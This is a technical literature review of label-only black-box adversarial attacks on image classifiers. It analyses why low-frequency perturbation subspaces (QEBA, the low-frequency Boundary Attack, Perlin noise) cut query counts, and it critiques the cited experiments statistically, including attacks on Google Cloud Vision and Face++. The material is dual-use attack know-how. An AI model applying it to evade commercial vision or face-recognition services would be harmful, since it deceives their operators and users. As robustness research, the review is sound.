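*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an equal-size control in a label-only attack. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the query results so far and uses that model to choose the next query. Bayesian optimisation works badly in high dimensions, so in practice the attack needs a small subspace, whatever its frequencies.

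The attacks targeted a ResNet-50, with at most 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 limit of 20 on the perturbation. They built perturbations from either low-frequency waves or the same or nearly the same number of random vectors.

| Patterns | Number | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency cosine waves | 3 × 18 × 18 = 972 | 64.38% | 54 |
| Low-frequency sine waves | 972 | 63.74% | 46 |
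| Both | 3 × 12 × 12 × 2 = 864 | 66.67% | 55 |
| Random vectors | 972 | 33.33% | 48 |

Low frequency nearly doubled the success rate at the same dimension. But the comparison didn't include a middle or high band, and the attack doesn't estimate a normal. The attack stops at its first success, so every earlier query has failed, and the statistical model can do little more than steer the search away from points already tried. In effect, Shukla and colleagues repeated Guo and colleagues' noise test many times per picture and added the random control it lacked.

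They also restricted Sign-OPT, which does estimate a direction from signs, to low-frequency waves. With the same 1,000 queries, its success rate on the ResNet-50 rose from 43.51% to 55.97% at an ℓ2 limit of 20, but only from 13.74% to 13.99% at a limit of 5. This comparison had no random or high-frequency control, so the gain could come from using low frequencies or from having fewer dimensions.

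Another way to keep the number of dimensions equal is to test one wave at a time. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added a single wave to a batch of images, counted how many labels changed, and repeated this for every frequency. Four ImageNet classifiers were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones, and the most effective waves had middle frequencies.

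Tsuzuku and Sato then chose one wave and used it on all pictures and all four classifiers. At an ℓ∞ norm of 10/255, it changed 38.7% of a ResNet-50's labels, while random noise changed 8.5%. On the other three classifiers, the wave changed 35% to 50% of labels and the noise 8% to 12%. At equal ℓ∞ norm, the wave's ℓ2 norm is about 1.2 times that of the noise, which favours the wave slightly, but not enough to explain a fourfold gap. The experiment measures the average effect of one pattern on many pictures, while a label-only attack needs the normal at one particular boundary point.

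The lowest frequencies seem to be poor choices. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) also added single waves, this time with a fixed ℓ2 norm of 15.7, and found that a normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

Their main ImageNet map shows only waves with up to 31 cycles across the picture, out of a possible 112. In cosine patterns, this range corresponds to a block of about 62 × 62, slightly larger than the 56 × 56 block that QEBA uses. The insensitive region is a small part of that block, and the map doesn't include fine patterns, so it is weak evidence against low-frequency attacks.

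The evidence that low frequency itself helps is weaker on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier was sensitive to nearly the whole range of frequencies, and that white-box perturbations against it were spread evenly over them. If the boundary normals are spread as evenly, restricting the search to a low-frequency block saves no queries. White-box perturbations against an adversarially trained classifier were concentrated in the lower frequencies, so a low-frequency block should capture more of that classifier's boundary normal.

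The most recent comparison of equal-sized bands relies on the classifier's loss, which a label-only attacker can't see. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 1,000 ImageNet pictures into square tiles, typically 8 × 8 pixels, and applied the cosine transform to each tile. They then added noise to one frequency at a time in all tiles, with the same limit on the size of the noise for each frequency.

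A 224 × 224 picture has 784 such tiles, so every band has 784 dimensions in each channel. The loss was highest for the low bands and fell unevenly towards the high ones in a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (a classifier with a different architecture) and an adversarially trained network. Each pattern in the lowest band is made of flat tiles, so it is a 28 × 28 picture enlarged eight times in each direction. This band is nearly the same subspace as the block that did best in Guo and colleagues' noise test.

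A limited search of the literature, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no comparison of low, middle and high frequency bands of equal size for label-only attacks that estimate the boundary normal. Attack papers tend to justify the low band by citing earlier ones. Li and colleagues cite previous work for the claim that low frequencies hold most of the gradient information and high frequencies contain more noise than useful content. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), an attack that uses the classifier's scores, cites Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues for the same claim, and keeps QEBA's 9,408 dimensions.

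A researcher with white-box access could run the missing control without an attack, by calculating the true normal at the boundary points that a label-only attack visits and measuring γ for each band directly.

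## Why do classifier boundaries lie closer in low-frequency directions?

The training images seem to be the main cause. Classifiers trained on ImageNet separate classes mostly by coarse, low-frequency features, and their boundaries lie closest in the directions that change those features. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 hardly show this pattern. The best evidence comes from *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), which measured the distance to the boundary in one frequency band at a time, then altered the training images to see whether the distances changed.

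### Measuring the distance in each band

An image's margin in a subspace is the ℓ2 norm of the smallest change within that subspace that alters its label. Measuring it requires white-box access. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the DeepFool attack, restricting its steps to the chosen frequency band. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, steps just far enough to cross it, and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. It can miss the smallest change, so the recorded margin is an upper bound on the true one.

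On a flat boundary, the margin within a subspace directly determines γ, the share of the normal that the subspace captures. A step of length 1 inside the subspace moves the picture at most γ along the normal, so if the boundary is at distance h, the margin is h/γ. For the earlier normal (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) and a picture 3 units from the boundary, the first two coordinates together capture 0.6 of the normal, so the margin is 3/0.6 = 5. The third coordinate captures 0.8, so its margin is 3/0.8 = 3.75.

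For ImageNet, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used 14 blocks of 16 × 16 cosine patterns along the diagonal of the coefficient grid, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Each block contains 1/196 of the patterns. If the normal were spread evenly over all frequencies, γ would be 1/14 in every block and every margin would be 14h.

For a ResNet-50 and 500 ImageNet images, the measured margins were small in the low-frequency blocks and large in the high-frequency ones. Two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, showed the same trend, as did blocks away from the diagonal. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also had smaller margins at low frequencies than at high ones, but on CIFAR-10 the margins were nearly the same in all bands.

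All blocks for one dataset are the same size, so these results come close to the comparison of equal-sized subspaces that label-only studies lack. But like Sharma and colleagues' gradients, they describe the boundary only near the original image.

The MNIST result is also evidence against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that image size explains the difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels, slightly smaller than CIFAR-10 images, yet they show the low-frequency pattern.

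### Changing the training pictures

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network creates boundaries only along features that help it distinguish the training classes. They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction carried information about the label. In a deep network trained on these data, the median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

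Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in real images, so researchers moved the information. They reversed the order of the DCT coefficients horizontally and vertically, then transformed the result back into an image. This swaps coarse patterns with fine ones without losing information. New networks trained on the flipped versions of MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at high frequencies and large margins at low ones, although the new curves weren't exact mirror images of the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the original margins varied little with frequency, so there was little difference to reverse.

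If the architecture alone had caused the low-frequency pattern, flipping the images would not have moved it. The architecture may still favour the ordinary arrangement, since a ResNet-50 trained on flipped ImageNet reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for one trained on the ordinary images. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped training on the flipped images at epoch 68 of 90 to save computing time, which could explain some of the gap.

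They also blurred each CIFAR-10 training picture by keeping only its coarsest 16 × 16 block of frequency patterns, a quarter of the total. A DenseNet-121 trained on these pictures had much larger margins at high frequencies than one trained on the originals. A few epochs of further training on the blurred pictures had the same effect on a network already trained on the originals.

Accuracy tests confirm that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks rely on fine detail, although a network trained without it can be nearly as accurate. The ordinary network labelled only 27.5% of blurred test pictures correctly. The DenseNet-121 trained on blurred pictures labelled 89.7% of the original test pictures correctly, about 3 points below the ordinary network.

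The reverse manipulation on MNIST showed that a network can leave useful information unused. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency 14 × 14 block from every training picture. A ResNet-18 trained and tested on what remained reached 98.7% accuracy, so the finer patterns contain nearly all the information needed to recognise a digit. Yet networks trained on complete digits had large margins at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers trained and tested on severely high-pass-filtered pictures could exceed 50% accuracy, using detail almost invisible to people. Where a boundary lies therefore depends on which of the available features the network learns to use.

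### Why do noise maps look different?

Yin and colleagues made noise maps that plot a network's error rate for one added wave at a time, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. A normally trained ResNet-50 was least sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which seems to contradict the ImageNet margins.

For CIFAR-10, the maps and the margins roughly agree, since both show that a normally trained network responds to nearly the whole spectrum. For ImageNet, much of the disagreement arises because the map covers only about the first four of the 14 blocks, so it can't show whether sensitivity falls in the other ten. The few insensitive patterns at the map's centre also barely raise a block's margin, because DeepFool can use the block's other patterns.

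The maps also use much larger changes, which don't adapt to the picture. Guo and colleagues' white-box attack on ImageNet needed an average ℓ2 norm of about 2, while the waves in the ImageNet map have a norm of 15.7. To cross a flat boundary at distance 2, a wave of that size must point in a direction that accounts for at least (2/15.7)² = 1.6% of the squared length of the boundary's normal. At most 61 perpendicular waves can therefore cross the boundary, or 185 if the norm of 15.7 applies to each colour channel separately. The map covers nearly 2,000 waves, and the network was highly sensitive to most of them.

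A flat boundary can't produce this result, so the waves must often reach the boundary where it bends towards the picture or where another class begins. The noise map therefore shows how a classifier responds to large, regular patterns, while the margins show where its nearest boundary lies. Both matter to a label-only attack because it starts far from the original picture and ends close to it.

### What does adversarial training change?

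Adversarial training raised the margins on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found this surprising for two reasons. The high-frequency margins of an ordinary ImageNet network were already much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training, which had an ℓ2 norm of at most 3. The perturbations produced while training on CIFAR-10 also had nearly all their energy at low frequencies.

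One proposal is that a small shift of the training pictures in some directions can make a network stop using features in others. An artificial dataset shows how this could happen. Its two classes lie a small distance to either side of zero along one direction and form alternating stripes, 10 units apart, along another. When the small distance was below 0.2, the network learned the stripes and did not use the gap between the classes. When it was above 0.5, the network used the gap and separated the classes with a nearly straight boundary, so moving the training points by a fraction of a unit in one direction had removed the boundaries in the other.

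Low-frequency perturbations could make a network stop using high-frequency features in a similar way. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network ignored high-frequency features that the ordinary network used. The artificial example shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that image classifiers work this way.

Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a network more robust to high-frequency noise but less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. When they added noise of norm 8 limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Results were similar for natural corruptions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under speckle noise from 70% to 82%, but lowered it under fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, from 90% to 73%.

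This loss is consistent with the larger margins, because fog and noise of norm 8 change a CIFAR-10 picture far more than the smallest successful attack does. A network whose nearest boundary is farther away can still make more errors under a large change.

The uneven rise in margins affects γ for a label-only attacker. On a flat boundary, γ in a band is h divided by the band's margin. If the high-frequency margins grow most, a larger share of the normal must lie at low frequencies, so a low-frequency subspace gives a better estimate of the normal. But the boundary is also farther away, so a better estimate doesn't by itself make the attack easier.

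### A starting direction built from one picture

The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues uses frequency information before it sends any query. They tested noise on small tiles, one frequency at a time, with separate results for brightness and the two colour channels. An attacker can't run this test on an unknown classifier, so Liu and colleagues looked for a substitute in the picture.

Their substitute is the standard deviation of each cosine coefficient across the image's tiles, which is large for coarse patterns and small for fine ones. They describe its correlation with sensitivity over the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 tile as strong for ordinary networks, but the values vary widely.

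| Channel | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Colour (blue) | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Colour (red) | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

All three networks were far more sensitive to noise in brightness than in colour. The ResNet-50's sensitivity to brightness noise fell from low to high frequencies, but so unevenly that it had almost no correlation with the picture's statistics.

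The attack builds its starting direction by drawing random noise for every coefficient, with the standard deviation measured in the picture, and transforming it back into pixels. It then keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to a ResNet-50's boundary along several such directions. RayS and ADBA in the table are earlier label-only attacks that start by making every pixel brighter.

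| Starting direction | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 49.7 |
| Picture of another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| All pixels brighter (RayS) | 0.518 | 147.8 |
| All pixels brighter (ADBA) | 0.354 | 114.9 |
| Signs of frequency-shaped noise | 0.078 | 28.9 |

The new direction starts 4.7 times closer than Gaussian noise in the ℓ∞ norm, but only 1.7 times closer in the ℓ2 norm. Taking signs probably explains the difference, because it makes all entries equally large, which gives the smallest possible ℓ∞ norm for a given ℓ2 norm. Random signs with an ℓ2 norm of 49.5, about the same as for the two kinds of noise, would have an ℓ∞ norm of 49.5/388 ≈ 0.13. On this estimate, shaping the noise by frequency brings the start about 1.6 times closer, and taking signs accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. The comparison includes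 no random-sign start to confirm this.

Uniform brightening is the lowest-frequency perturbation, and it has by far the largest ℓ2 distances in the table. This agrees with the insensitive centre of Yin and colleagues' map. A low-frequency subspace benefits from coarse patterns such as blotches and gradients, but the completely flat pattern adds little.

Liu and colleagues also report that their starting direction agrees better with the signs of the ResNet-50's gradient than the other starting directions do. To explain this, they offer a theorem that the expected agreement is positive if the noise correlates with a stand-in for the gradient. The attack doesn't appear to meet that condition. It draws its noise without knowing any sign of the gradient, so each draw is as likely as its opposite, and the average agreement with any fixed gradient must be zero. Shaping the noise can increase the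 magnitude of the agreement but can't make its average positive.

They also took the largest 2% of gradient components and measured the runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. The average run was about one value long in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers, so the strongest parts of the gradient change sign at the finest scale, even though low-frequency noise raises the loss most. The two findings are compatible because a subspace with γ = 0.5 leaves three quarters of the normal's squared length outside it.

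### Do vision transformers have the same pattern?

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and compares them with one another, so it might respond to frequencies differently from a convolutional network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured only convolutional networks, and a limited search of work up to 2026 found no measurements of transformers' margins in each frequency band. Studies that used other measures have produced conflicting results.

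Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, used white-box methods to attack convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They then compared the networks' accuracy on the original and attacked images after blurring both to different degrees. With strong blurring, convolutional networks were equally accurate on both sets, and a gap in accuracy grew as the blurring decreased. For three transformers on CIFAR-10, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points when only low frequencies remained. They conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

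The blurring test may understate the role of low frequencies in convolutional networks. These networks also mislabel many clean pictures after strong blurring, which leaves the attack little accuracy to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in another test on a ResNet-18 by combining the lower frequencies of an attacked picture with the higher frequencies of the original. Accuracy fell gradually as they took more frequencies from the attacked picture. This gradual fall fits the even CIFAR-10 margins better than an effect confined to high frequencies would.

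*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) is consistent with the blurring test. Its attack shifts the phase of the waves in a picture, which moves their crests and troughs. Changing only the highest frequency band worked better than changing all bands against a ResNet-50, but was the least effective option against a transformer. By contrast, *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet and spread over the whole spectrum for transformers.

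| Study | Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | Accuracy on blurred attacked pictures | Middle and high | Low and middle |
| *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* | Success of phase changes in one band | High | Low and middle |
| *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* | Frequencies in the perturbation | Low | All |
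| Liu and colleagues | Loss under noise in one band | Low | Low |

None of these measures is a margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. A white-box attack without a frequency limit can succeed using one band even if another would also have worked, and changing a wave's phase alters the image in proportion to that wave's strength. Liu and colleagues' test comes closest to what a label-only attacker needs to know, because it uses random noise and bands of equal size. It gives the same qualitative result for transformers and convolutional networks.

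*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that white-box attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, succeeded about as often at low frequencies (79%) as at high frequencies (82%) under an ℓ∞ limit. These models therefore have boundaries within reach in both bands, but the success rates don't show which boundary is closer, because an attack counts as a success no matter how far within the limit the boundary lies.

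### Images, architecture or training?

Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues suggest that networks therefore learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. The flipping experiment supports the idea that the cause lies in the data, but it moves the energy and the useful features together, so it can't separate their effects. CIFAR-10 helps to separate them because its pictures also have most of their energy at low frequencies, yet networks trained on it have nearly even margins across frequencies. The spectrum of the pictures therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern, and the frequencies of the features that a network uses to tell the classes apart matter more.

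The training objective also can't be the original cause, because ordinary training produces a strong low-frequency pattern on ImageNet and almost none on CIFAR-10. It can still change the pattern considerably, as adversarial training does. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) changed the pattern directly by adding a term to the training objective that controls which frequencies the network responds to. The paper measured this response by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the picture. Because this transform preserves length, a band's share of the gradient's squared length corresponds to γ², but measured at the picture itself rather than at the boundary. The frequencies the networks were most sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

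Architecture seems to have little effect on the overall trend. Several convolutional networks had the same trend in their margins on each dataset, and the transformer in Liu and colleagues' test was also most sensitive at low frequencies. But the exact frequency of peak sensitivity differs between networks. When Liu and colleagues built their starting direction from only the ResNet-50's most sensitive frequency, the success rate rose by 8.5 percentage points against that network at 50 queries, but fell by 21 points against a vision transformer. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture is therefore safer using a broad range of low frequencies than a single one.

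## How do the low-frequency boundary attack and QEBA work, and how many queries do they save?

Both attacks modify an existing label-only attack by drawing its random perturbations from smooth patterns instead of the full space. The low-frequency boundary attack modifies the Boundary Attack, and QEBA modifies HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, smoother perturbations alone seem to cut queries by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3. Some published savings are larger, partly because the attacks also changed in other ways.

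### The Boundary Attack with smoother noise

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a picture that the classifier already mislabels and brings it closer to the original in small random steps. One iteration works like this:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a bell curve, and scale the whole perturbation to a length of δ times the current distance to the original.
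2. Add the perturbation, then correct the picture so that its distance to the original is the same as before. The picture has moved sideways, on a sphere around the original. Submit it.
3. If the attack still succeeds there, move the picture towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and submit it again.
4. Keep the new picture if it passes this test as well. Otherwise go back to the old one and draw new noise.

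The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. On a flat boundary, about half of all small sideways moves should succeed, so the attack shrinks δ when far fewer do. It raises ε when inward moves usually succeed and lowers it when they usually fail. The attack has converged once ε approaches zero.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0), the attack succeeds above height 1, and the current picture is at (3, 1). With δ = 0.2, an upward move around the circle leads to about (2.74, 1.58). Moving 1% closer to the original gives (2.71, 1.56), which is still above height 1, so the attack keeps it. A downward move would fail, and the attack would draw another random move.

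The final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but reaching them typically takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

Guo and colleagues changed step 1 to draw the noise from a block of coarse cosine patterns. The sphere, the inward move and the rule for keeping a picture stay the same. This smooth noise should leave the picture on the successful side more often, so the attack has to redraw the noise less often.

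They compared the two versions in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and at most 30,000 queries per attack. The median number of queries needed to bring the MSE below 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

### How much of this saving comes from frequency?

By Guo and colleagues' count, the modified attack also uses one query per iteration instead of the original attack's two. They fixed δ at 0.2, which removed the need to test the sideways move separately. The last column of the table compares iterations instead of queries.

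| Goal | Boundary Attack | Low-frequency version | Saving in queries | Saving in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE below 0.001 (median) | 4,020 queries | 1,128 queries | 3.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Average ℓ2 norm of 6.98 | 14,217 queries | 2,926 queries | 4.9-fold | 2.4-fold |

About half of the saving therefore comes from skipping a query. But the two changes may depend on each other, because a fixed step as large as 0.2 might not work with ordinary noise.

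The flat-boundary model shows why. Let h be the distance from the original picture to the boundary, D the distance from the original to the current picture, and a the component of the sideways direction along the boundary normal. A sideways step of length δD moves the picture δDa along the normal, and the curve of the sphere moves it back by about hδ²/2. The picture stays on the successful side only if a is larger than δh/(2D).

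Guo and colleagues' white-box attack suggests a typical h of about 2, and their success threshold corresponds to D = 12.27. With δ = 0.2, a sideways move at that distance needs a > 0.016. This threshold is more than six standard deviations for noise from the full space, so practically every move would fail. For a block of 28 × 28 patterns with γ = 0.5, it is 1.6 standard deviations, and about one move in 18 would succeed. If γ is near that value, low-frequency noise makes it possible to use fewer queries per iteration. Guo and colleagues don't report results for the original attack with a fixed δ, which would have tested this.

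Low-frequency noise also reduced the queries needed by NES (natural evolution strategies), an attack that uses the classifier's scores. With the same number of queries per step, the median for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, again a 1.8-fold saving.

The medians behind the 3.6-fold figure include only successful runs. If the original attack failed on more pictures within 30,000 queries, leaving those pictures out makes it look faster than it was.

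The other detail could favour the low-frequency attack. It chooses the size of the cosine block separately for each picture, by starting several runs with each of four sizes and dropping the least successful half every 500 iterations. Guo and colleagues equate 30,000 queries with 30,000 iterations, which suggests that they count the queries of only one run. With two runs per size, an attacker who succeeded at iteration 1,128 would have sent 8 × 500 + 4 × 500 + 2 × 128 = 6,256 queries, more than the original attack's median. If the count does include every run, half of the pictures needed only about 140 iterations per run. It is unclear from the paper which count was used. An attacker who fixes the block size in advance avoids the extra runs.

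### Perlin noise

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) worked on the same idea at about the same time, and their paper *Guessing Smart* provides a comparison with fewer complications. They replaced the Boundary Attack's noise with Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures. The method places a random slope at each point of a coarse grid and blends smoothly between them, so neighbouring pixels get similar values. Brunner and colleagues expected these patterns to be very similar to Guo and colleagues' low-frequency noise.

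The targeted attacks on an InceptionV3 classifier used 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, each with a random target label. An attack counted as successful once the ℓ2 norm of the change fell below 25.89, equivalent to an MSE of 0.0025. Both versions of the attack started from the same pictures and used the same rules for step sizes, so only the noise differed.

| Queries | Ordinary noise | Perlin noise |
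|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 8% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 17% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 47% |
| 15,000 | 33% | 57% |

With Perlin noise, the attack needed 2,500 queries to reach the success rate that ordinary noise reached after 5,000. After 5,000 queries, it came close to the rate that ordinary noise reached after 15,000. Perlin noise therefore reduced the number of queries two- to threefold, similar to the savings in iterations for the low-frequency boundary attack. With 1,000 pictures, the 24-point gap at the end is about 11 times its standard error.

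The attack's behaviour also fits the explanation that smooth sideways moves succeed more often. Brunner and colleagues' attack shrinks its steps after each failure and resets them after 50 failures in a row. Such runs were common with ordinary noise and very rare with Perlin noise.

Smooth noise combines well with information about where to change the picture. Brunner and colleagues multiplied the noise at each pixel by the difference between the current picture and the original, so that the attack mostly changes regions that still differ. This mask alone raised the success rate at 15,000 queries from 33% to 44%. Combining it with smooth Perlin noise raised the rate to 80%, and adding gradients from a surrogate classifier raised it to 85%.

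### QEBA, step by step

Li and colleagues built QEBA on HopSkipJump, which uses information from failed moves as well as successful ones. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, groups QEBA with the methods that improve HopSkipJump's gradient estimate.

QEBA prepares its subspace before sending any queries, as a list of n = 9,408 patterns. It then runs HopSkipJump's loop and changes, in substance, only how each round draws its test perturbations:

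1. Draw 9,408 random weights from a bell curve, one for each pattern.
2. Multiply each pattern by its weight and add them up. This gives one perturbation.
3. Repeat until there are 100 perturbations, then test and average them as HopSkipJump does.

The average is a weighted sum of the same patterns, so it lies in the subspace too. Li and colleagues tried three sets, each with 9,408 patterns:

- **QEBA-S** (spatial) enlarges small random images of 56 × 56 pixels in each colour.
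- **QEBA-F** (frequency) uses the coarsest 56 × 56 cosine patterns in each colour.
- **QEBA-I** (intrinsic) learns its patterns from the gradients of other classifiers.

For QEBA-I, Li and colleagues calculated the gradient for each of a reported 280,000 images in five trained networks that they could inspect (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16, WideResNet and GoogleNet), then averaged each image's five gradients. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these averages. PCA finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the gradients' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the largest share of what remains, and so on.

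For example, the gradients (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have a total squared length of 20. The first principal component is the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which accounts for 18 of the 20, so an attacker limited to one direction would choose it. QEBA-I keeps the first 9,408 components and uses a fast approximate version of PCA to make the calculation feasible in 150,528 dimensions.

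### What do 50 image pairs show?

Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. One picture in each pair was the original, and the other supplied the wanted class and the starting point. These are the shares of attacks that reached an MSE of 0.001:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
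| 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Each pair counts for 0.02, so at 5,000 queries the attacks succeeded on 8, 20, 21 and 18 pairs. The standard error of a success rate p from 50 pairs is √(p(1 − p)/50), which is 0.052 at p = 0.16 and 0.069 at p = 0.40. If the two rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.052² + 0.069²) = 0.087. QEBA-S leads HopSkipJump by 0.24, or 2.8 standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The other leads over HopSkipJump in the table are between 2.0 and 3.0 standard errors. If all the attacks used the same 50 pairs, as they seem to have, the true standard errors of the differences are probably smaller, because a pair that is hard for one attack is also hard for the others.

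The differences between the three QEBA variants are too small to support a ranking. At 5,000 queries, the best and worst differ by three pairs, or 0.6 standard errors. A six-point gap would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only with about 500 pairs. The largest gap between variants on ImageNet is 0.32 for QEBA-S against 0.20 for QEBA-I, at a stricter MSE of 0.0001 and 10,000 queries, and even that is only 1.4 standard errors.

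Interpolating the success rates between rows gives an estimate of the queries saved. HopSkipJump reached 0.50 at 10,000 queries, and QEBA-S should have reached it at about 6,500, a 1.5-fold saving. HopSkipJump reached 0.84 at 20,000 queries, and QEBA-S should have reached it at about 14,000, a 1.4-fold saving. At an MSE of 0.0001, HopSkipJump reached 0.28 after 20,000 queries, while QEBA-S reached 0.32 after 10,000, a saving of slightly more than twofold.

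All of these savings are below the fourfold saving that the flat-boundary formula predicts for γ = 0.5. A γ between 0.30 and 0.37 would produce savings of this size, so the captured share may be lower than 0.5 at many of the boundary points the attack visits. Curvature and the fixed step schedule could also reduce the savings.

*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, a later paper from largely the same group, plots the cosine between the estimated and true gradients during attacks on 50 ImageNet pairs. The cosine stayed below about 0.04 for every method, including all three QEBA variants. With 100 samples per estimate, the formula gives 0.041 at γ = 0.5, which is closer to the measurement than the 0.06 in the QEBA paper. Attacks with more accurate estimates also reduced the MSE faster, as the theory predicts.

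### Other datasets and online services

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets with a limit of only 2,000 queries, again using 50 pairs. They attacked two related networks, ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-50. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classifier had to decide whether the person's mouth was slightly open.

| Dataset and MSE limit | Network | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
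|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.005 | ResNet | 2% | 60% | 42% | 4% |
| | ResNeXt | 4% | 76% | 66% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0005 | ResNet | 26% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| | ResNeXt | 32% | 88% | 72% | 64% |
| CelebA, 0.0001 | ResNet | 20% | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| | ResNeXt | 24% | 60% | 56% | 72% |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | ResNet | 24% | 54% | 52% | 46% |
| | ResNeXt | 20% | 40% | 38% | 36% |

Every variant beat HopSkipJump in every row, although QEBA-I's lead on the MNIST ResNet is a single pair.

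The large gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about small pictures in general, because Zhang and colleagues first enlarged these pictures to 224 × 224 pixels. An enlarged CIFAR-10 picture has 49 times as many pixels but no new detail, and nearly all of its content fits into the coarsest 32 × 32 cosine patterns. The 56 × 56 block therefore contains both the coarse and the fine detail of the original picture. The enlargement also explains why Zhang and colleagues found the gradients of a CIFAR-10 classifier concentrated at low frequencies, even though networks trained on pictures of the original size have nearly even margins across frequencies.

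QEBA-S beat QEBA-F in all eight rows, by 2 to 18 points. No single gap is conclusive, but two equally good attacks would rarely produce eight results in the same direction. One possible reason is that interpolation weakens fine patterns during enlargement. A pattern that alternates from each small pixel to the next loses about two thirds of its energy, while a flat pattern loses none. QEBA-S therefore puts more weight on the coarsest patterns, whereas QEBA-F weights its whole block evenly. The uneven weighting should give better estimates if the coarsest patterns hold most of the normal. The earlier 50 pairs showed no such lead, so the difference may depend on the budget or the dataset.

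Both research groups also attacked online services, but with very few pictures. Guo and colleagues changed the top label that Google Cloud Vision gave a photograph of a dog, and after 1,000 queries the changes to the image were fairly hard to notice. The original Boundary Attack had not reached an MSE of 0.001 on that service after 8,000 queries. Li and colleagues tried to make the face recognition service Face++ match a photograph of a woman to a man in another picture. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJump's image still showed a second pair of eyes, while QEBA's changes were smaller and smoother. The follow-up on nonlinear projections repeated the Face++ attack on 40 pairs with up to 2,500 queries, and all three QEBA variants had a lower average MSE than HopSkipJump.

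These services accept only images whose colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so Li and colleagues round each image before sending it and use the rounded perturbation in the average. The perturbations in their ImageNet experiments are so small that rounding would erase them. At a distance of 50 from the original, a sampled perturbation has a length of about 0.0003, while rounding moves an image of this size by about 0.4. The attacks on online services therefore probably needed a larger sampling distance.

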